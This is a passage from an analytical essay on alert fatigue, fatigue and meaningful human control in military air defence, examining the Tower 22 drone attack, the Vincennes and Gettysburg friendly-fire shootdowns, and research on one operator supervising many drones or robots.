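Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, came closer to measuring the habit itself. They found that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient lowered acceptance further. Workload itself had no detectable effect, and responses to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time.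 If the same holds for radar crews, removing repeated alerts might reduce alert fatigue considerably, while shortening shifts would have little effect on it.

Computer security centres are a closer comparison, since their analysts also look for rare attacks by people trying to hide. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed analysts about their alarms. The 99% is one participant's estimate, not a measured rate. Analysts said many of these alarms were technically correct but had a harmless cause, such as a colleague's legitimate work that resembled an attack. A radar alert for a returning friendly drone is also technically correct but still takes up the crew's attention.

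*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (Layman and Roden, 2023) compared two groups reviewing simulated alarms. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86% were. The second group was 40% slower. Its median precision, the share of alarms it called real that were real, was also 47% lower, but part of that gap would appear even with no loss of skill, because more of the alarms were false. Someone who accepts 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones will be right about 90% of the alarms they accept in the first set and only 59% in the second. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught.

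Evidence from air traffic control is a further reason for caution. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 warnings of possible mid-air collisions at US control centres and found that 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more of the real ones or reacted more slowly. They had often spotted the conflict and redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

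The arithmetic of rare threats also applies to air defence, and so, probably, does the finding that people pay less attention to each alert when they get more alerts per decision. The override rates do not apply, because the operators' circumstances differ. A doctor has the patient's history, and air traffic controllers know which aircraft to expect and get alerts that are real about half the time, while a radar operator may know only an object's direction, height, distance and speed. Soldiers on watch also have a stronger motive than most doctors or analysts to take an alarm seriously, because an attack could hit the building where they sleep.

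Some evidence suggests that this motive matters. Modern War Institute's *Understanding the Counterdrone Fight*, by two battalion commanders, describes a brigade whose bases in Iraq and Syria were attacked more than 170 times. People there went to bunkers up to several times a day, sometimes for hours. They stayed alert and learned to move at the first static from the loudspeakers. The commanders do not report how many of the alarms were false, and taking shelter is simpler than judging a radar track. But people seem able to tolerate frequent alarms if enough of them are real. Tower 22 had largely escaped the attacks, so its crew had much less experience of real alarms.

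### Was it alert fatigue?

To show alert fatigue at Tower 22, investigators would need a log of earlier alarms and evidence that the crew responded to them less and less. The Washington Post account contains no count of false alarms. The best evidence for alert fatigue is that crew members attributed two objects to birds or distance. People might do this after seeing many birds on a radar that could not classify what it detected. Birds do cause false alarms, and TWZ's *Here Is What Really Happened* cites sources who say that birds set off the air defences around Washington several times a month in some seasons. But a crew that has never had a false alarm may also mistake a drone for a bird.

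Distraction, which can make a crew miss something even on its first night at the base, explains at least as much of the failure. Crew members said that watching the friendly drone land might have kept them from scrutinising the unknown object, and the militants may have timed their attack for that moment.

Exhaustion is a better-supported explanation than alert fatigue, because the investigators named it. A rested crew might well have looked back at the radar or turned the camera within four minutes. But it would still have had a radar that could not identify drones, little useful practice and doubts about whether it was allowed to wake the whole base. Unclear authority probably did more harm than tiredness, since someone only had to order everyone to take cover, and the crew did not have to identify the object with certainty or shoot it down. The Army shortened the shifts, assigned more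 leaders and added training all at once, so its response does not help to separate the causes.

### Cutting the number of alerts

Counter-drone crews in Iraq and Syria used the bearing, altitude, range and speed of each track to distinguish drones from birds, balloons and friendly aircraft. The brigade's commanders credit much of its success to having nine or more people together in each operations centre. Early software required up to 14 mouse clicks to examine a track and use a countermeasure against it. A Modern War Institute article warns that so many steps would be deadly against a swarm.

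Manufacturers now promise to do more of the sorting in software. In Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage*, a director at the defence company L3Harris argues that suppliers must reduce operators' workload by turning fragmented sensor data into effective decisions. This could help if the software combines the radar, camera and radio signals for one object into a single track, so the crew sees one alert instead of three. If it only hides doubtful tracks, it raises the threshold for an alert, and some of the hidden tracks will be drones.

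Laboratory results can make such software look better than it is. One kind of detector listens for the radio link between a drone and its controller. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) trained one to distinguish a drone in contact with its controller from ordinary background signals, which it did with a balanced accuracy of 0.992. With a controller switched on but no drone present, the detector reported a drone in 30 of 60 scans. A false-alarm rate of 1% is therefore little guide to a detector's reliability unless the test included the harmless things that look most like a threat. The paper proposes letting the detector defer when it is unsure, which would avoid some false confirmations but leave those cases for someone else to resolve.

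Software can also attach an uncertainty estimate to each alert so that operators know which to doubt. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tested one such estimate. It seemed useful across all detections, but mainly because it flagged errors that already had low detection scores. Among confident detections, the ones an operator would act on, it ranked errors no better than the detection score did.

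Independent tests of whole systems in the field are scarce, and their results are mostly secret. Between November 2019 and March 2020, a Pentagon team flew 281 test sorties against 11 counter-drone systems at five sites in the Middle East and the surrounding region. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, judged detection adequate for most of the systems, though operators of several reported limited training and experience. Its public summary gives no false-alarm rates. The tests used drones under 20 pounds, not the larger types militias later flew at US bases.

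More recent tests may have been too easy. The brigade in Iraq and Syria found that its practice drones, built from different materials, were easier to shoot down than the enemy's and gave a false sense of confidence in new weapons. *Countering the Swarm* (2025) makes the same criticism of prototype testing across the Pentagon. The DoD Office of Inspector General originally planned to review how the services follow guidance on testing, but its *Reannouncement of the Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) narrowed the review to whether the systems work together, so it will not settle whether the tests are too easy.

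In a test relevant to Tower 22, testers would fly in a realistic copy of an attack drone while a friendly drone was landing, near the end of a 12-hour night shift. They would record how long the crew took to order people into the bunkers, and how many times that week the crew had given the same order after mistaking a bird for a drone.

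## Two naval shootdowns, in 1988 and 2024

Unlike the night crew at Tower 22, the crews of two American cruisers saw a threat where there was none. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024, the USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The two men in the destroyed jet ejected and survived.

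In both cases, a captain chose to fire at something that he and his team believed was attacking. Each crew had formed its own view of the target, so neither decision was a mere formality, but both views were badly wrong. On the Vincennes, overload and awkward displays probably did much to mislead the crew. On the Gettysburg, faulty equipment and poor training explain more of the error, and there is little public evidence on fatigue.

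### What the crew sees and who decides

Both ships had the Aegis combat system, which links a ship's radar, displays and missiles through central computers. The crew runs it from the combat information centre, a room with no view of the sky. Operators see each aircraft or missile as a symbol, with figures for its range, height, speed and course. The captain and senior officers also have large screens that show the wider situation.

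A captain gets most information from other people. On the Vincennes, an identification supervisor sent identification friend or foe (IFF) queries to unknown aircraft, a tactical information coordinator called out range and altitude, and other officers ran the air defence. The captain decided whether to fire. Aegis could track many targets at once, but it did not identify aircraft types, so the crew had to judge what each contact was.

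IFF provides a last check before a launch. According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, the Gettysburg's missile system automatically sends an encrypted query called Mode 5 before any shot, and blocks the shot if it receives a valid reply. This can save a friendly aircraft, but it can't identify an enemy, because neither a hostile missile nor a friendly jet with failed equipment replies.

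### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the 1988 shootdown, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed his findings. Crowe's review opens the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

In May 1987, missiles from an Iraqi jet killed 37 sailors on the Navy frigate Stark, which waited too long to respond and never fired back. Commanders then received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Like a lower alarm threshold, this made mistaken shots more likely. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civil aircraft shared, and intelligence reports had warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend.

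On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes and the frigate Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards them. The flight lasted seven minutes. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide what to do, because the aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute and he needed to act before it came much nearer than ten miles.

Rogers and his team were also fighting at least two groups of boats, monitoring a helicopter that had come under fire, and tracking an Iranian patrol aircraft that could have been guiding an attack. Rogers had taken tactical command of two other warships as well. One of the Vincennes's guns was out of action, so the ship had to keep manoeuvring to bring the other to bear. At one point it heeled sharply in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots.

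Soon after the airliner took off, the identification supervisor picked up a reply in Mode II, a military IFF mode, with a code that intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced an F-14. The Airbus was not transmitting in Mode II, and Crowe thought the reply might have come from another aircraft. The supervisor had set the "range gate", the area from which the equipment accepts replies, over Bandar Abbas. The gate did not follow the selected aircraft, so someone had to move it by hand as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, which made a stray reply more likely.

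The range gate is a good example of interface burden. It worked as designed, but it required an extra manual step that a crew in the middle of a gunfight could easily forget.

One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label. The Vincennes called the aircraft repeatedly on military and international distress frequencies and got no answer. Rogers gave the order to fire at 06:54:05 UTC.

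### A descent that the radar did not record

Rogers received the correct range and altitude until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, some 20 seconds before his order. The tactical information coordinator then reported that it was descending. He estimated that it had previously reached 11,000 feet, but at the time of firing it was above 13,000 feet and still climbing. Three other people in the room supported his belief, though Crowe was not sure they had reached it independently. Crowe called this by far the most puzzling mistake.

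The display made the mistake easier because it showed altitude without a trend, so an operator had to compare the latest figure with an earlier one to tell a climb from a descent. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, visited a mock-up of Aegis, and Crowe concluded that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted the vital data on the large screens so that officers wouldn't have to keep shifting their attention.

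A reused track number may also have contributed. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner under one number, then adopted another that the frigate Sides had assigned. The old number later went to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. Anyone who called up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude. This would explain why the crew saw a descent that the radar data for the airliner did not show. But the coordinator remembered reporting the descent at 11, 10 and nine miles, ranges that fit the airliner rather than a distant aircraft.

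Fogarty's team suspected that stress and fixation on the task might have led the coordinator to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he was expecting. How much to blame on strain depends on which explanation is right. A calm operator could also enter an outdated track number, so if that was the error, the system for numbering tracks was largely at fault. If the coordinator saw the right figures and misread them because he expected an attack, strain is a much better explanation.

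### Whether the errors changed the decision

Crowe argued that none of these errors was critical. Without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could use a civil IFF mode or none at all. Even at 13,000 feet, an aircraft nine miles away could have attacked the ship. Crowe thought the report of a descent was unlikely to have been decisive because it came so late.

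But Crowe weighed the errors one at a time, which makes them look less important than they may have been together. Rogers thought it unusual that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor, for example, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Suppose he had started with a one-in-ten belief that it was attacking. Suppose also that the military IFF reply, the off-centre course and the descent each seemed three times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner. The odds would then change as follows:

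- with none of the three clues, 1 to 9, or a 10% chance of an attack
- with any one of them, 3 to 9, or 25%
- with all three, 27 to 9, or 75%

These numbers are illustrative, and the last step assumes that the clues were independent, which they may not have been. If the coordinator reported a descent because he already believed the aircraft was an F-14, his report added no new evidence. The Patriot crew's IFF check on the Tornado in 2003 was redundant in the same way.

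David Carlson, the captain of the nearby Sides, was following the same aircraft but was not in the gunfight, and he judged that it was not a threat. He was a different person with different information, so the comparison is far from a controlled experiment, but it suggests that an officer with fewer things to do could reach the right answer in the time available.

Crowe's point is still strong, because Rogers faced an unidentified aircraft that came straight at his ship during a battle and ignored his warnings. He might well have fired even if his crew had reported every fact correctly. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a 1992 thesis described by The Black Vault, also considers organisation and context, not just stress. Overload and poor displays probably made a wrong decision more likely in a situation that was already dangerous for any airliner.

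### What TADMUS changed and measured

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace it to the incidents involving the Vincennes, which shot down a harmless aircraft, and the Stark, which did not stop a dangerous one. Researchers built a laboratory with six workstations that simulated those in an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre, so that they could put different teams through the same events.

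*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a new set of displays that the programme developed. The designers drew on two accounts of how experienced people decide. In recognition-primed reasoning, a person matches the situation to a familiar pattern and acts on it. In explanation-based reasoning, the person builds a story that accounts for the evidence and checks whether it is coherent. The prototype supported both kinds of reasoning, with one display that plotted a contact's movements over time, including its height, and another that set out the evidence for and against an assessment.

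In baseline tests, existing systems served even experienced officers poorly. Morrison and colleagues then tested eight expert teams on their usual displays, with or without the prototype. With the prototype, the teams needed fewer exchanges to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

These results are encouraging, but they apply more directly to the Stark's failure to stop a real attack than to the Vincennes's firing on a harmless aircraft. Taking more defensive action against real threats is good only if the crew does not also fire at more airliners. The measure most relevant to Flight 655 would be how often a team held its fire when a harmless aircraft looked dangerous, reported separately from how often it stopped a real attack.

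TADMUS also studied training. McCarthy and colleagues describe a self-paced shipboard trainer, developed partly because budget cuts, smaller crews and more time overseas had increased the need to train at sea. In one experiment from this research, training significantly changed how well teams performed, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. This doesn't show that stress is harmless, because a laboratory can raise the workload but can't make people fear for their lives. After seven years, the programme turned to combining training with decision support. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, sets out the research plans for that last phase.

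### Faults that the Gettysburg's watch did not know about

The Navy had 36 years to improve Aegis between the two shootdowns. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the Gettysburg as the first ship of its class to complete an extensive modernisation, which included significant upgrades to its air defences. The cruiser was sailing with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose jets were striking the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea.

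The Navy released its 152-page investigation, with many redactions, in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote it at length. They report that the Gettysburg had trouble for weeks identifying friendly aircraft before it fired on two of them.

Link 16, the data link that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had been unreliable for weeks. On the night of the shootdown, it failed from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. The Gettysburg fired its first missile at 11:25 p.m. by the same clock, more than two hours after the main outage ended. The outage may still have left the crew with an incomplete picture, and TWZ's account describes numerous losses of the link in the days and hours before the shots.

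The faults in the IFF system mattered more directly. The display sometimes showed old IFF data or failed to show Mode 5 replies, and the system sometimes failed to match IFF data with the tracks that ships share through another network. The sailors on watch did not know the system was malfunctioning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift in the combat information centre had changed as the jets were returning, and that the new operators were unaware of the fault.

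Other sources of information were also weak then. A helicopter was landing on the Gettysburg, so the crew had reduced the ship's main radar coverage, and the radar on an E-2D early-warning aircraft had problems. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists these problems but also says that no mechanical failures contributed. That claim is hard to accept because investigators cited the poor condition of the IFF system and the data link in their conclusion about the captain's decision.

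The Houthis responded to the American strikes sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. Later, watchstanders on the Gettysburg wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two F/A-18s approached the carrier, they appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

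### What a missing reply is worth

A calculation shows why an unnoticed IFF fault is dangerous. Suppose one in ten contacts approaching the carrier is hostile, and hostile contacts never send a valid reply. Suppose also that one friendly aircraft in 50 fails to reply when the ship's equipment is working.

| State of the ship's IFF | Friendly aircraft with no reply | Chance that a silent contact is hostile |
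|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 in 50 | 85% |
| Failed completely | All | 10% |

Silence raises the chance of a threat from 10% to about 85% when the equipment works (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.85), but leaves it at 10% when the equipment has failed. An operator who doesn't know about the failure will still put the chance at about 85%, even if he is wide awake and reasons perfectly. The Gettysburg's IFF was intermittent, so the true figure would lie between 10% and 85%.

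The automatic block on firing at friendly aircraft has the same weakness. It works only when the ship receives and processes a valid reply, so a fault can remove the protection without anyone noticing. A display that marked a contact "IFF unavailable" instead of "unknown" would at least show the crew that the check had not happened.

But the fault does not excuse everything, because the investigation found "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly, according to The Washington Times. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that people throughout the chain of command missed warning signs or failed to voice concerns, and relied too heavily on the ship's technology. That reliance resembles automation bias, though the technology had not advised the crew to fire. The crew treated the lack of a friendly marking as positive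 identification of a missile.

### Two missiles and almost five minutes

The two men in the first F/A-18 were approaching the carrier when they saw a missile leave the Gettysburg. They assumed it was aimed at a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it struck.

About a minute later, the Gettysburg fired at a second jet, whose crew turned on the afterburners and tried to outrun the missile. Accounts differ on how the jet escaped. The AP reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, which would mean someone on board recognised the mistake and could still correct it. According to the investigation, as quoted by Air Force Times, the aviators saw the missile's motor burn out and felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, before it exploded in the water. Their account fits a miss better, in which case human control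 of the missile had no part in saving the jet.

The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

At 11:25, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a cruise missile, which was the staff's first sign of trouble. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was then overseeing operations, did not order anyone to cease fire or hold fire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, other calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

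Both missiles left the ship between 11:25 and 11:26. A cease-fire order after the first report could not have saved the first jet, and it would have had to come within about a minute to prevent the second shot. The rest of the delay mainly endangered the third jet and any others still in the air. Investigators nevertheless found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

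### What the Navy wrote about fatigue

Task & Purpose reported that investigators cited "physiological and psychological factors" that may have reduced the ability of the Gettysburg's sailors to understand what was happening. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reported that investigators noted crew fatigue may have played a role.

Neither account identifies fatigue as a main cause. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists a lack of integrated training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the strike group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The summary does not mention fatigue in connection with the Gettysburg. The AP emphasises poor training and too much reliance on technology.

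A blunter sentence, "Fatigue was contributory to the crew cutting corners on maintenance", comes from a different investigation and concerns sailors on the Truman whose work on the carrier's arresting gear preceded the loss of another F/A-18 in May 2025. The Aviationist also lists fatigue among the contributing factors in the Truman's collision with a merchant ship in February 2025. The Navy released all these reports together, so a reader could easily attribute a finding about one incident to another.

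Investigators named fatigue in those two cases, which suggests that they had weaker evidence for it on the Gettysburg. But this is uncertain, since different teams may have used different standards, and Breaking Defense describes the Gettysburg report as the most heavily redacted of the four. The crew may have been tired, since TWZ puts the shootdown shortly before 2 a.m. local time and they had been fending off drones and missiles, though some of the operators had just come on watch. The operators' sleep and duty hours over the preceding days would be much better evidence of fatigue than the time of the shootdown.

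### Repairs and retraining

A senior Navy officer told reporters that the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis. Another said that the IFF problem extended beyond cruisers, and that the Navy had worked with industry to find and fix the software across the fleet. He said the wider effort to fix faulty software was still under way. The Navy had also begun 15 training initiatives, led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare.

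Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending it to dozens of Navy units so that they could change their policies and practices. This was useful because some people had known that the IFF system was unreliable, but the news did not reach the watch on the Gettysburg that had to use it. Software repairs will reduce IFF failures, but crews will still need to report the remaining ones at every change of shift.

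The figures for money and training measure effort, so the Navy would need other evidence to show that crews now make fewer mistakes. It could test crews in an exercise where trainers disable IFF without warning and bring friendly aircraft back unexpectedly. The trainers should also send in simulated missiles, because a crew could otherwise pass the test by never firing.

### Interface, fatigue, training and command

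In both cases, the crew mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat during combat, but the causes were less similar.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the crew believed | An F-14 was attacking | Cruise missiles were approaching |
| What was there | An airliner climbing in an air corridor | Jets returning to their carrier |
| Misleading evidence | A military IFF reply and a report of a descent | Missing friendly identification and a belief that all jets had landed |
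| Strain | Overload and very little time | Combat stress and possibly fatigue |
| Official view of the captain's decision | Prudent, given what he believed | "neither reasonable nor prudent" |

Interface problems seem to have been the most important factor on the Vincennes. Its radar recorded the aircraft climbing, but the crew had to work that out from changing figures while following several other events. Better displays would probably have helped, and so would fewer tasks. Nothing in Crowe's review suggests that lack of sleep mattered. A crew with the same equipment would have had a much better chance of noticing the climb on a quiet day.

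More sleep or a quieter watch would not have corrected the failures of training and command on the Gettysburg. The ship's IFF system was faulty, and nobody had told the watch. The crew also had little practice with the rest of the strike group. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The crew had taken no part in planning that night's strikes and did not properly understand when the aircraft would return.

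Fatigue could still have affected whether anyone questioned the tactical picture. Investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not intervene forcefully. Tired sailors may be less likely to challenge a captain, but so may sailors who are inexperienced or unsure of the plan. The published evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

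The official verdicts are also hard to compare because investigators judged the two captains by different standards. Crowe asked what was reasonable "given what was in his mind at the time", and on that basis found no culpable conduct on the Vincennes. He even recommended withdrawing one officer's administrative censure, and the defense secretary agreed. The Gettysburg investigators asked whether the decision was right given all the information available to the captain. Rogers would have fared worse under that standard, since his ship's sensors had recorded the climb. Hodges apparently believed that missiles were approaching, so he might have fared better under Crowe's.

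The standard used in 2025 is better for meaningful human control. A captain's sincere belief may excuse him, but it does not give him an accurate picture of what he is attacking. Others share responsibility for that picture. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. He said a proper assessment of the group's equipment and proficiency would have encouraged a more questioning attitude and more effective backup.

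## One operator in charge of many machines

The Vincennes and the Gettysburg each had a roomful of people to judge a few contacts. Armed forces now want the reverse, with one person in charge of several drones or even a hundred. This would greatly reduce the number of people needed, since a Reaper needs a whole crew for one aircraft and an FPV pilot in Ukraine steers one drone at a time. Field exercises suggest that a trained person can direct about a hundred small robots and only occasionally be overloaded. But nobody in those exercises had to judge whether a target was legitimate, which is the decision that meaningful human control is about.

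### How many robots one person can handle

"Fan-out" is the number of robots that one person can run at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get the robot working properly again.

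Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 15 seconds, one operator can manage 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 robots. After helping one robot, the operator has 60 seconds to help the four others before the first needs attention again. Each robot therefore takes 15 of every 75 seconds, or a fifth of the operator's time.

This assumes that no two robots need help at the same moment and that the operator notices immediately when one does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the interaction time. If each robot waits 15 seconds for the operator, fan-out falls to 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

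They measured the waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, in two half-hour sessions. One session had nearly twice as many changes of plan as the other. The drones flew themselves, while the operators changed routes and schedules and, in most versions of the software, armed and fired the weapons.

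The longest waits occurred because an operator had not noticed that a drone needed help. These waits accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was 36% with the most automated version, which armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

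Another version warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. Some operators focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the result suggests that software meant to reduce workload can also take up attention.

Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, even with waiting time included. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the two most common versions of the formula both overestimate how many robots people manage. In their analysis, the larger the gap between how long a robot can work alone and how long its operator thinks it can, the further the operator falls short of the theoretical maximum.

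Real interventions can also take much longer than 15 seconds. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, taking manual control of a drone in trouble took about 38 seconds and replanning routes about 51. But each drone needed attention only about once every 263 seconds, and many interventions were five-second checks before take-off, so by these figures one operator could still manage roughly nine to twelve drones.

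### What the formula leaves out

Neglect time ends when a robot's performance drops, for example because it is stuck, lost or idle. A robot that is efficiently doing the wrong thing, such as a drone flying smoothly towards the wrong building, still performs well by that measure, so the formula gives the operator no reason to look at it.

The formula also treats the operator's time as something to minimize. If the operator in the example cuts each intervention from 15 seconds to five, fan-out rises from five robots to 13. This is an improvement when the task is to free a robot from a ditch, but when the task is to approve an attack, the operator who thinks least appears to have the greatest capacity. Sharkey's requirement of sufficient time to deliberate conflicts with minimizing that time, because each additional minute of thought reduces the number of machines one operator can control.

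In earlier simulator studies, the number of machines one operator could manage depended on what the operator had to decide. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine experiments on drones, missiles and air traffic control. Operators managed four or five vehicles when they had some help with navigation and had to approve the software's proposals. They managed eight to 12 with more automation, which the paper associates with letting software act unless a person vetoes it.

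But in the study with the most machines, 12 Tomahawk missiles, their own table classifies the operators as still approving mission decisions, while navigation was fully automatic. Much of the increase may therefore come from automating navigation, which does not require taking away operators' power to approve mission decisions.

Keeping that power does not guarantee that operators use it well. In one of the nine experiments, a test of armed drones by Dunlap, software proposed targets and routes, and the operator could accept, reject or replace each plan. Operators stayed in the loop throughout, but they got used to the proposals being correct most of the time and started to approve them with little scrutiny. At higher levels of automation, they destroyed more things that were not targets. Dunlap's team tried groups of four, six and eight drones and limited its final design to four.

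### A hundred robots in a mock town

The best evidence that one person can direct a very large group of machines comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They belonged to one of the programme's two main teams and studied that team's commanders during the final exercise, at an urban training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, which was meant to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles in the same exercise.

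The robots were small, cheap wheeled vehicles and drones. In a typical mission, they searched the town for information, used it to find a high-value target, and then secured the target. Mock enemies and explosives could disable them over a Bluetooth link. A disabled ground robot had to drive to a "medic" before it could continue, and a disabled drone flew back to the launch area.

The commander worked from a room with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander could run a plan prepared in advance or order a new "tactic", such as surveying a building. Software chose suitable robots, and the robots planned their own routes and tried to resolve traffic jams themselves. Drones with low batteries could swap places with fresh ones. In Oregon State University's account of the work, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback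 who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

The fan-out formula does not fit the Fort Campbell exercise well because it assumes that each robot needs separate attention. One order there could send out a whole group, and at one point a commander prepared a single tactic for close to 60 vehicles.

The 100 vehicles were not all real, nor were they all active at once. On 16 November, when visitors came to watch, the team had 91 real robots and later added 30 simulated ones. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles, so at least 12 were simulated. Many were disabled, blocked or waiting for batteries. In the final shift, the team set out 140 real robots and added 50 simulated ones, but two commanders shared the work.

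### How often the commander was overloaded

Adams and colleagues used sensors to estimate the commander's workload. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks used these readings to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking load every five seconds. The headset had no eye tracker, so for visual load the researchers used an average from a model of a different task, supervising a single drone. They combined these loads into a score out of 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. They also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

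Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 showed overload, which is 3.1%, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The published figure of 3.2% comes from dividing by only the estimates that did not show overload. None of the 12,181 estimates showed underload, so these commanders were not suffering from the boredom that affects people who watch for rare signals.

Workload was much higher than average in some periods. During the 35 minutes the visitors were watching, 16.2% of estimates showed overload. The commander was trying to keep as many robots as possible in the air and began clearing traffic jams by hand instead of letting the software do it. After the visitors left, the share fell to 4.7%, although the team then added the 30 simulated robots.

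The table uses the vehicle numbers planned for each shift and the published counts of overload.

| Shift | Commander | Real robots | Simulated robots | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | A | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 13 November | A | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14 November | A | up to 93 | up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 12 November | B | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 16 November | B | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
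| 17 November, 12:00 | B | up to 118 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | B | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |

Commander A was overloaded most often with only 26 simulated robots and least often with the largest group. Commander B's overload tended to rise with the number of robots, but the two worst shifts also included the visitors and a failing radio network. The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while that network was down and B was trying to send orders to 30 simulated robots. In this exercise, unreliable equipment and hurried orders seem to have strained the commanders at least as much as the number of robots did.

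The commanders' accounts fit this. Commander A felt "red lined" when he or she could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. When position reports arrived at least half a minute late, Commander A said, "We were flying blind." Commander B did not recall being too overloaded to perform, but felt physically tired after standing for more than three hours.

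These results deserve considerable weight because the team used real robots, dealt with trouble from the wind and the network, and spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week. Good design was a major reason that tired people could keep a very large group of machines working. For example, the commander could think about the mission when the software was able to allocate vehicles.

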